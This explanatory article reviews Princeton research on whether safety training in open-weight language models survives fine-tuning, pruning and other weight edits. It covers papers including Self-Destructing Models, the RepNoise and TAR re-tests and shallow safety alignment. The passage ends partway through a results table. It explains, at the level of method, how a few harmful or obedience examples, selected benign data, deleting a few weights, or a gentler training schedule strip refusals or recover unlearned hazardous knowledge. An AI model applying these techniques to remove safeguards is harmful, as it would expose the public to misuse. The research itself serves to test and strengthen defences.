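# How durable open-weight model safeguards are, in the research of Princeton's POLARIS Lab

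## What are open-weight safeguards, and why did Henderson's group test them?

A large language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that computes with them. Training sets the weights, which store everything the model has learned, including grammar, chemistry and the tendency to decline certain requests. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model through a website or programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

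A safeguard is a property that a developer trains into a model to prevent misuse, such as refusing harmful requests or lacking hazardous knowledge. Peter Henderson's POLARIS Lab at Princeton University studies whether safeguards survive once other people have the model's weights. Henderson trained in both law and computer science. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Peter Henderson*, lists a J.D. and a Ph.D. from Stanford, and joint appointments at Princeton in computer science and in public and international affairs. His group also writes on legal questions. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues point out that readers can interpret an AI company's written principles differently.

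The best open-weight models are nearly as capable as the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

### What publication takes away

The developer of a closed model can monitor traffic for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, ban customers, fix weaknesses after they are found, or withdraw the model. These defences work only because every request passes through the developer's computers. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Copies run on private machines that nobody monitors, and no one can recall the copies.

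Some years earlier, Henderson and four Stanford colleagues had reviewed the alternatives in *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). The paper gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that users ran themselves, so they could disable its output filter by removing a few lines of code. Licences that forbid harmful uses can be enforced only if someone identifies the offender and a court can reach them. Vetting users is also unreliable. Meta gave its first Llama model only to applicants who agreed to its terms, but the weights soon leaked onto BitTorrent. Export controls on advanced chips may stop someone from training a large model from scratch, but adapting a finished one takes far less hardware.

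The only safeguards left are those the developer has built into the weights. Keeping every model closed would avoid the problem, but it would also lose some benefits. AISI says open weights allow private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research that need direct access to a model's internals.

### Refusing, relearning and forgetting

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its development. After its initial training, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The developer then trains it on example conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests. This is usually followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's weights towards the answers people prefer when they compare alternatives. Both steps change the weights without adding a separate filter to the model file.

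Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A law firm might do it to get contract summaries in its house style. Each of the $m$ training examples has a standing instruction $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and a wanted answer $a_i$, and fine-tuning looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the existing weights $\theta$ that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible:

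$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

The formula has no term for keeping the model's earlier behaviour, so the old refusals remain only if the new data happens not to disturb them.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets people fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and, for each large weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices for a rank-8 addition hold about 65,500 in total.

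Unlearning is training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a finished model, so that the model can provide little useful information even if its refusals fail. In a common version, the developer pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards random noise, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

### A model that resists retraining

*Self-Destructing Models*, which appeared at the AIES conference on AI and ethics in 2023, started from the assumption that powerful weights will get out sooner or later, by release or by leak. Henderson and colleagues did not try to make harmful adaptation impossible. They wanted it to cost so much that an attacker would do as well starting from a blank model, and they wrote the attacker's advantage as a difference:

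$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{data}(\theta) = \max_{f} M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f} M(f(\theta^{r}, D_n))$$

Here $D_n$ is the attacker's dataset of $n$ examples, $f$ ranges over the ways of adapting a model that the attacker has the resources to try, and $M$ is the resulting score on the harmful task. The first term uses the published weights $\theta$, and the second uses random weights $\theta^{r}$. If the difference is zero or less, the published model gives the attacker no advantage over starting from random weights with the same data.

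In each round of training, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the current model on the harmful task for several steps. The developer then adjusts the starting weights so that the attacker gets a worse result after fine-tuning, while a second term in the objective keeps performance high on a desired task. This method, a form of meta-learning, targets the harmful ability the model would have after fine-tuning, whereas earlier methods tried to remove the ability from the model as it stood.

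The researchers ran a small test with BERT-tiny, a language model with a few million weights, and a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify each person's profession but resist being fine-tuned to identify the person's gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender from ten examples. The attacker could try 50 fine-tuning configurations and keep the best, and the researchers ran this whole search six times with different random seeds and data. At every dataset size, the blocked model did about as well at identifying gender as a model with random weights, and it could still identify professions. The older scrubbing method made no visible difference once the attacker had fine-tuned the model. Rehearsing 16 attack steps was enough to block attackers who took up to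 1,000.

That last number is encouraging, but the test left out most of what makes the problem hard. The harmful task was choosing between two labels, the defender knew the task in advance and had data for it, and the attackers used only ordinary fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues left tests of larger models and stronger attackers to later work, warned against overconfidence in the mechanism, and expected a back-and-forth in which attackers would learn to overcome some defences.

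### What ten examples undo

Ordinary commercial models had no such protection, and in 2023 Henderson and another group of co-authors measured how much that mattered. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, they fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies forbid, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

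Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model does not refuse. The figures below are stricter because they count only answers with the top rating of 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
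| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, nothing harmful in them (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a general instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents on OpenAI's service. The obedience examples are in some ways a harder problem for a company that screens its customers' data, because none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged any of them. The last two rows involve no attacker. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, which a well-meaning business might use. Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the damage. The model may forget its earlier training as it learns new material, or training for helpfulness may conflict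 with training for harmlessness.

They also tried mixing 100 examples of safe behaviour into the 100 harmful ones. This lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. A company can require this mixture when customers use its fine-tuning service, but not when people download a model and fine-tune it themselves.

Both models are old by now, but newer open-weight models have the same weakness. In its 2026 tests of such models, AISI still described refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. AISI hardly needed to reverse it for its cybersecurity tests, because the safeguards barely interfered with them. One leading model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but a few repeat attempts got past its refusals.

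### Which harmless data does the damage

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for an explanation of the odd Alpaca result in the individual training examples. They ranked the harmless examples by their resemblance to ten known harmful ones, comparing either the model's internal representations of the examples or the directions in which training on them would push the weights. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked examples and again counted top harmfulness ratings, now over 520 harmful requests and with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

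A random 100 examples from Alpaca gave a rate of 13.0%. The 100 whose representations were closest to those of the harmful examples gave 71.0%, slightly more than 100 openly harmful examples did (65.8%). The researchers read the selected examples and found many lists and a lot of arithmetic, so they tested those formats directly. A random 100 list examples gave 39.4%, and a random 100 mathematics examples gave 56.3%. He and colleagues also rewrote the answers in the original random 100 as lists, which raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. I think this comparison is the most telling, and at least as good as the headline figure, because it changed only the format.

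He and his colleagues conjecture that this happens because a refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, and training on answers that open with "1." may shift the model away from opening with an apology. The rewriting experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The selected examples also weakened other models, though less. Llama-3-8B went from 25.9% with random data to 57.0% with the selected examples, and Google's Gemma-7B went from 34.2% to 49.3%.

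The same ranking can also help honest developers. Training on 100 random examples from a dataset of school mathematics problems gave a harmfulness rate of 41.0%, compared with 19.4% for the 100 least like the harmful examples. The safer set also improved mathematics less, raising accuracy on test problems from 18.4% to 19.2%, compared with 21.0% for the random examples. Harmfulness rates varied widely over the five runs, so the size of the safety benefit is uncertain.

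### Durable against whom?

A business that fine-tunes a model on the Alpaca dataset and an attacker who fine-tunes it on ten harmful examples both make it less safe, but the business's accidental damage is much easier to prevent. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) separate the average case, whether an ordinary user will remove a safeguard by accident, from the worst case, whether any determined attacker can remove it on purpose. They call a safeguard durable if removing it by changing the weights is impossible or significantly harder.

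"Significantly harder" means little unless we know for whom and with what tools. Qi, Wei and their co-authors compare safeguards to safes with burglary ratings. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. In the 2009 standard from UL, the American certification company, plain TL-15 covers attacks on only the door and front face, and a safe needs the separate TL-15X6 class to cover the body as well. A buyer who knows these limits can bolt the safe into a wall to protect its body and schedule guards' rounds to fit the 15 minutes.

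In security research, a threat model states what an attacker has, wants and can do. For open-weight models, it has to assume the attacker can do a lot, because someone who has downloaded a model can work on it for months and start again from a fresh copy after every failure. Developers who claim that a safeguard is durable therefore have to test it against every kind of change to the weights or name the attacks that the claim covers.

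By 2024, two research teams had published defences, RepNoise and TAR, that they reported could withstand extensive fine-tuning, and US policy documents had begun to suggest durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open models. If the tests behind such claims were too easy, regulators and developers could approve releases by relying on protection that did not exist. An attacker can also alter a model without fine-tuning, by deleting some of its weights, and Boyi Wei and colleagues at Princeton had already begun to look for the weights that refusals depend on.

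## Where in a model does its safety training sit, and how little must be removed?

Engineers who want a smaller model often prune it, which means deleting the weights whose loss does the least damage. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the same tools to look for weights that a model needs for refusing harmful requests but hardly needs for anything else. They then deleted those weights and measured what the model could still do. They call each of these weights a "neuron", meaning one number in a weight matrix, although elsewhere the word often means a whole row or column.

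### Scoring one weight at a time

Their main score, SNIP, comes from earlier work on pruning. Take a prompt with a known response, and let the loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the negative log of the probability that the model gives that response. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one weight $W_{ij}$ changes. Deleting the weight moves it from its present value to zero, so the weight times the gradient estimates how much the loss would change. The score is the average size of that product over a dataset $D$:

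$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\left|\,W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}(x)\,\right|$$

This estimate is rough because it assumes that the slope stays constant as a weight goes to zero and that no other weight is removed.

Wei and colleagues computed the score twice, each time from 128 examples. The first set paired harmful requests with refusals that Llama-2-7B-chat had given. The second came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, after the researchers had filtered out anything related to safety. In each row of each weight matrix they took the top $q$% of weights by refusal score, $S^s(q)$, and the top $p$% by ordinary-task score, $S^u(p)$. They then removed the second set from the first:

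$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p)$$

Suppose a row has only ten weights, with the invented scores below, and we take the top 30% on each list.

| Weight | Refusal score | Ordinary-task score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

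Weight 3 might have a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 1.5 on the refusals, which gives a refusal score of 0.75. The top three weights for refusals are 1, 3 and 7, and the top three for ordinary tasks are 1, 2 and 5. The set difference is weights 3 and 7, which are in the top three only for refusals. Weight 1 has the highest refusal score, but it stays in the model because deleting it would also damage performance on ordinary tasks.

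### Removing directions instead of single weights

LoRA fine-tuning changes a whole matrix along a small number of directions, so Wei and colleagues built a second version of the method that works on directions, which they call "ranks". Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. They collected the inputs $X$ that a layer receives while the model produces refusals, and computed the outputs $WX$. Then, in a step they named ActSVD, they found the output directions that carry most of $WX$ using singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into directions ordered by importance.

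If the columns of $U^s$ are the leading refusal directions, the projection $\Pi^s = U^s (U^s)^\top$ keeps only the part of an output that lies along them. The same steps on ordinary examples give $\Pi^u$. The researchers then subtracted this matrix from $W$:

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W$$

Read from the right, the formula first takes $\Pi^s W$, the part of the layer whose output lies along the refusal directions. Multiplying by $(I - \Pi^u)$ then removes whatever part of it lies along the ordinary-task directions. The remainder matters for refusals and is at right angles to the ordinary-task directions, so this projection corresponds to the set difference used for single weights. The edit has the same mathematical form as a LoRA addition.

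### What the deletions did to Llama-2

Wei and colleagues tested the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat on 100 harmful requests that they had kept out of the scoring. They asked each request plainly, then with an adversarial suffix (a string that a search procedure has optimised to make models comply), and then five times with random sampling, where a single compliant answer counted as a success. They measured utility as average accuracy over six tasks, such as school science questions and common-sense reasoning. The unedited 7B model had an attack success rate near 0 on plain requests and an average accuracy of 0.58.

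| Model and amount removed | Plain requests | Adversarial suffix | Five samples | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 7B, 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 7B, 6 of 4,096 ranks | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 13B, 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 13B, 120 of 5,120 ranks | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who tests models. With under 1% of its weights gone, the 7B model lost no measurable ability and still refused 94% of plain requests, so a simple safety check would have passed it. It failed almost every time under the other two attacks. (The unedited 7B model already failed against some suffixes, so not all of that 0.97 is due to the deletion.)

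Guessing would score about 0.375 on average across the six tasks, since three offer two options and three offer four, so "accuracy above 0.5" is less reassuring than it sounds. A fall from 0.58 to 0.51 loses about a third of the model's margin over guessing. When the researchers skipped the separation step and deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, accuracy dropped to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Deleting only the top refusal direction lowered it to 0.38.

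The safety measure is also less reliable for those damaged models. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked the usual refusal phrases, so a model that can no longer write a proper sentence scores as fully compromised. This problem affects the edits that left accuracy intact much less, but the test still does not establish that the replies were useful to anyone with bad intentions.

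To see where refusals and ordinary ability depend most on the same weights, the researchers took the top 5% of weights on each list and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. In the toy example, that is one weight out of five, or 0.2. The overlap was lower in the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, than in the attention layers, which move information between positions. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads. For over half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy, yet deleting the most accurate heads broke refusals less efficiently than set difference did. Many heads therefore contain easily readable information about harm that refusals do not depend on.

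Deleting the weights with the lowest refusal scores made the 7B model slightly more robust to repeated sampling. On the 13B model, deleting weights by their SNIP scores helped a little, but using an alternative score called Wanda made the model less robust.

### Freezing the weights that matter

If fine-tuning breaks refusals by damaging this small set of weights, a developer could protect the model by holding them fixed. Wei and colleagues tested this on the 7B model by freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores, fine-tuning the rest on harmless Alpaca examples, and measuring attack success on plain requests.

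| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing helped only when the attack was tiny and most of the model's weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues infer that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original mechanism, but they did not look for such pathways in the fine-tuned models. A simpler possibility is that a frozen weight keeps its value but receives different inputs once the weights before it have changed.

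On either reading, the result counts against the paper's suggestion that sparsity may explain why fine-tuning undoes safety so easily. The top tenth of weights by refusal score should include nearly all of those whose deletion broke the model's safety, yet freezing that tenth made almost no difference. Sparsity does explain why deleting a few well-chosen weights works, but it may not be what makes safety brittle under fine-tuning. The experiments covered only one family of models. They also compared refusal only with general ability, so they don't show whether another narrow habit, such as answering politely, would be just as easy to remove.

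### The first few words

Henderson's group offered another explanation the same year. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests. The base version of Llama-2-7B has had no safety training, but when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model that has only learned to continue text can already finish a refusal, so training can make it look safe by changing only the opening.

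To check whether real training had produced this shortcut, they compared the safety-trained and base models' predictions at each position of a harmful answer. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later. Consistent with this, when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it harmfully in 42.1% of cases. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

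The results of fine-tuning are consistent with this. When a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and 87.9% after six, and the model's predictions shifted most at the start of the reply. This would also explain why freezing weights failed, since an attacker has to change only the opening words, and many different weights can influence those.

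Qi, Panda and their co-authors tried two remedies. One was to train the model on artificial answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. With 256 such examples mixed with ordinary ones, the success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of the model's answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. This training also reduced the accidental damage that harmless fine-tuning does to the model's safeguards, but harmful fine-tuning still broke them.

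The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. It multiplies the training signal for each token $y_t$ by a factor

$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)]\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model's probability for that token, $\pi_\theta$ is the current model's, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so $w_t = 1$ and training proceeds normally. As the new model makes the token more likely than the original did, $w_t$ shrinks towards zero and learning at that position stops. A larger $\beta_t$ stops it sooner, and the researchers made $\beta_t$ much larger for the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, attack success was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. The price on school mathematics was an accuracy of 37.4% instead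 of 41.7% for Llama-2, and nothing for Gemma. As with mixing in safe examples, a company can enforce this rule only on its own fine-tuning service.

Later work has mostly supported the account of shallow training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives it mathematically, for two common training methods, from a base model's tendency to continue whatever text it is given. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of training on three models. This training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, and the resulting models were better at resisting answers that someone else had begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) complicates the account. It found that signs of harm inside a model become easier to detect as a harmful reply gets longer, so the model's internal recognition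 of harm extends further into a reply than its refusals do.

### What held on newer models

Later work partly supports the finding about MLP layers. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, whereas Wei and colleagues removed weights. For one 7B pair, they used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. MLP layers hold most of a model's weights, so the comparison partly reflects how much the researchers copied. Copying the best single block of four layers, in the lower middle of the network, produced only 13 refusals, even though deleting a small part of a model may be enough to break refusal.

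Later work supports a weaker version of the claim that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the top-ranked 1% of weights in newer models and had GPT-4o judge the answers, which avoids the problem with key phrases. On Llama-3-8B, noise on the weights that SNIP ranked highest raised attack success from 15.3% to 37.6%, while noise on a random 1% left it at 15.6%. Using their own score, which draws on a second model's judgement of safety, to choose the weights raised it to 59.1%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parts for each token), attack success rose from 3.2% to 9.8% with SNIP and to 24.2% with their score. The critical weights were also in different places than in the earlier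 work. In ordinary models, many were in the middle layers, especially in one part of the attention mechanism, and in mixture-of-experts models they were in late MLP layers.

It is more doubtful that a model has one fixed "safety region". In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the SNIP scoring with ten different sets of harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the weights common to all ten selections made up 29% to 42% of the weights that appeared in any of them, depending on the cut-off. After set difference, the figure fell to between 17% and 24%. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Ten random selections would have almost no weights in common, so the overlap is not due to chance, but the weights selected depend heavily on the examples used. Several different small deletions might each be enough to break refusals.

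Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, are even more sceptical that safety can be separated from ability. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights, then filtered the weight changes from later fine-tuning. Keeping the changes along those directions strengthened both useful and harmful learning, and removing them weakened both. This is not a direct replication of ActSVD, which uses a layer's outputs rather than changes in the weights, but the results make a clean separation look unlikely.

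Some direct evidence supports the idea that fine-tuning bypasses a model's refusal mechanism rather than removing it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internal signals of a safety-trained model before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but a signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up stronger. Supplying a refusal-style opening cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights, as one would expect if the old mechanism were still there. Harmful training data may damage the mechanism itself. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples weakened the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B.

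Freezing weights can also work under gentler conditions than Wei and colleagues set. Qi, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify news articles, updating only the tenth of its weights with the lowest safety scores. Attack success rose by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 10.4 when they updated a random tenth. Freezing guards only against accidental damage, since an attacker can unfreeze the weights.

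## Do published claims of tamper resistance survive re-testing?

RepNoise and TAR, unlike frozen weights, are meant to keep protecting a model after release, when someone else fine-tunes it on harmful data.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues from Princeton and Google retested both defences. Their team included Nicholas Carlini, who had co-written a 2017 paper that broke ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. The team attacked the checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) that the defences' developers had released, using only fine-tuning, the one kind of attack both defences were meant to stop.

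### RepNoise: turning harmful representations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, started from the view that safety training leaves harmful material intact inside a model and merely routes around it. RepNoise is an attempt to destroy that material by training the model on three terms at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

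The first term keeps the model's loss low on ordinary text. The second has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less probable. The third measures how far the model's internal representations of harmful text are from random noise at each layer, and training shrinks that distance. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the terms.

Rosati and colleagues added the noise term because the other two terms mostly made changes to the last layers that an attacker could quickly undo. Depth did seem to matter, since the protection disappeared when they kept RepNoise from changing roughly the first third of the layers in Llama-2-7B-chat. Leaving the last third unchanged made almost no difference.

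They then fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and had a classifier score its replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the strength of the attack. The RepNoise model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, which Qi and colleagues describe as refusing over 90% of the test questions.

Rosati and colleagues also reported that more aggressive fine-tuning could defeat RepNoise, as could fine-tuning on harmful questions from a different dataset than the one used to build the defence. The second weakness is serious because a defender cannot choose the attacker's data.

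### TAR: rehearsing the attack

The second defence is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their main aim was to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and keep it out, though they also tried TAR on refusals.

They measured that knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to hazardous knowledge, so that the test itself does not spread dangerous information. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses should score about 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions.

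TAR begins with ordinary unlearning. This brings the WMDP score down to near chance, but fine-tuning easily reverses it. The developer then applies the meta-learning idea from *Self-Destructing Models*, simulating attacks of 64 steps and adjusting the starting weights $\theta$ to solve:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

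Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights the attacker ends up with. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, averaged over a collection $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ of simulated attacks, is low if the attacked model still cannot handle the hazardous text $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$. The last term keeps the model useful on ordinary text before anyone attacks it, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between these goals.

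TAR differs from Henderson's earlier method mainly in how it measures the attacker's failure. The earlier method drove up the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried that on a large model, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. They instead maximised entropy, training the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens after an attack. In the simulations, this thwarted the attacker for all 64 steps.

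They tested the result against 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. Average accuracy on WMDP biology after the attacks was 31.3%, while models protected by four other methods returned to between 57% and 60%.

### Running the same attack five times

Qi and colleagues first repeated the attacks on RepNoise with minimal changes. The original code used the attacker's training examples in the same order every time, so they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range of their results, but at two of the three attack strengths, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

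They did the same with three of TAR's own 28 tests. The original paper reported no recovery of biology knowledge in two of them and partial recovery, to about 45%, in the third. Over five repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%.

Picking the best of five runs is fair here because an attacker can do the same. If one run in five succeeds, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success, so a defence that usually holds provides very little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

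The training software also mattered. When Qi and colleagues replaced the RepNoise team's own training program with a widely used public one, the defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. The original program calculated the attacker's loss over everything in each example, including the question and the blank padding added to short texts, so part of the simulated attack's training went into predicting padding. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. When they repeated the experiment with fresh attack data and 699 new test questions, RepNoise still made no significant difference.

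### Why TAR's attackers had been failing

By slightly changing the training schedule, Qi and colleagues made one of TAR's unreliable attacks succeed consistently with the same amount of compute. They had first examined why the original attacks sometimes failed. In the failed attacks, the loss jumped during the first few steps, and the gradients, which set the size of each change to the weights, were enormous. The researchers suspected that these oversized changes wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. A schedule that kept the early changes small removed most of the jump, and the loss then fell smoothly to near zero.

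If this diagnosis is right, TAR has a version of the flaw that its developers had found in the older method, which hinders the attacker only at the start. In the original TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues noted that whenever TAR kept hazardous knowledge low under attack, the model's general ability was low as well. This fits the diagnosis, because it looks like the model broke during training. They considered this acceptable, since keeping the model useful after tampering is the attacker's problem. But an attacker who can see the damage has a reason to try a gentler start.

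Tamirisa and colleagues instead took the plateau as a sign that TAR worked as intended. In a later analysis, they showed that the attacked model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about the first 200 steps, which is what TAR trains for. Both accounts could be true, since the training may have produced the plateau and the plateau may still depend on the attacker taking large early steps.

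### Knowledge that was hidden

WMDP is usually scored by checking which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its next token. TAR's first checkpoint scored about 25% this way. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's normal chat format, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-4o and human readers identify which option it had chosen. Accuracy rose above 45% without any change to the weights. Even under the standard scoring, adding the usual beginning-of-text token raised accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%. The original score overstated how much knowledge the model had lost, because the model had partly lost the ability to name the right letter in that format.

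Fine-tuning offers a stricter check. If a model has really lost some knowledge, training it on data that does not contain that knowledge should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, using either the obedience examples from their 2023 study or the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had picked out, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. (Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could mitigate both kinds of attack, so on this point the two teams' results conflict.)

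Training the TAR model on its "retain set", text that the developers had chosen as safe for the model to remember, restored most of its score on WMDP biology. Some of this text might have helped with the test, because it came from a collection filtered for relevance to biology, with only the cell biology taken out. But in some runs, training on biology text also restored the scores on chemistry and cybersecurity, and biology text could hardly have taught the model cybersecurity. It is more likely that the model had retained the knowledge all along.

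Training on unrelated data does not always restore a model's biology knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, which raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% but its WMDP biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This result is encouraging for an honest user who wants an economics model, but it does not show that the biology knowledge is gone. A single successful recovery is enough to show that the model still had it. Łucki and colleagues, including Wei and Henderson, reached a similar conclusion about other unlearning methods at about the same time.

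### What the protection cost

TAR's developers released a second checkpoint while Qi and colleagues were working, and changing the question format no longer exposed its knowledge. The checkpoint's WMDP biology score stayed between 24% and 28% in all four formats tested, but it did badly at much else.

| Test | Undefended | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
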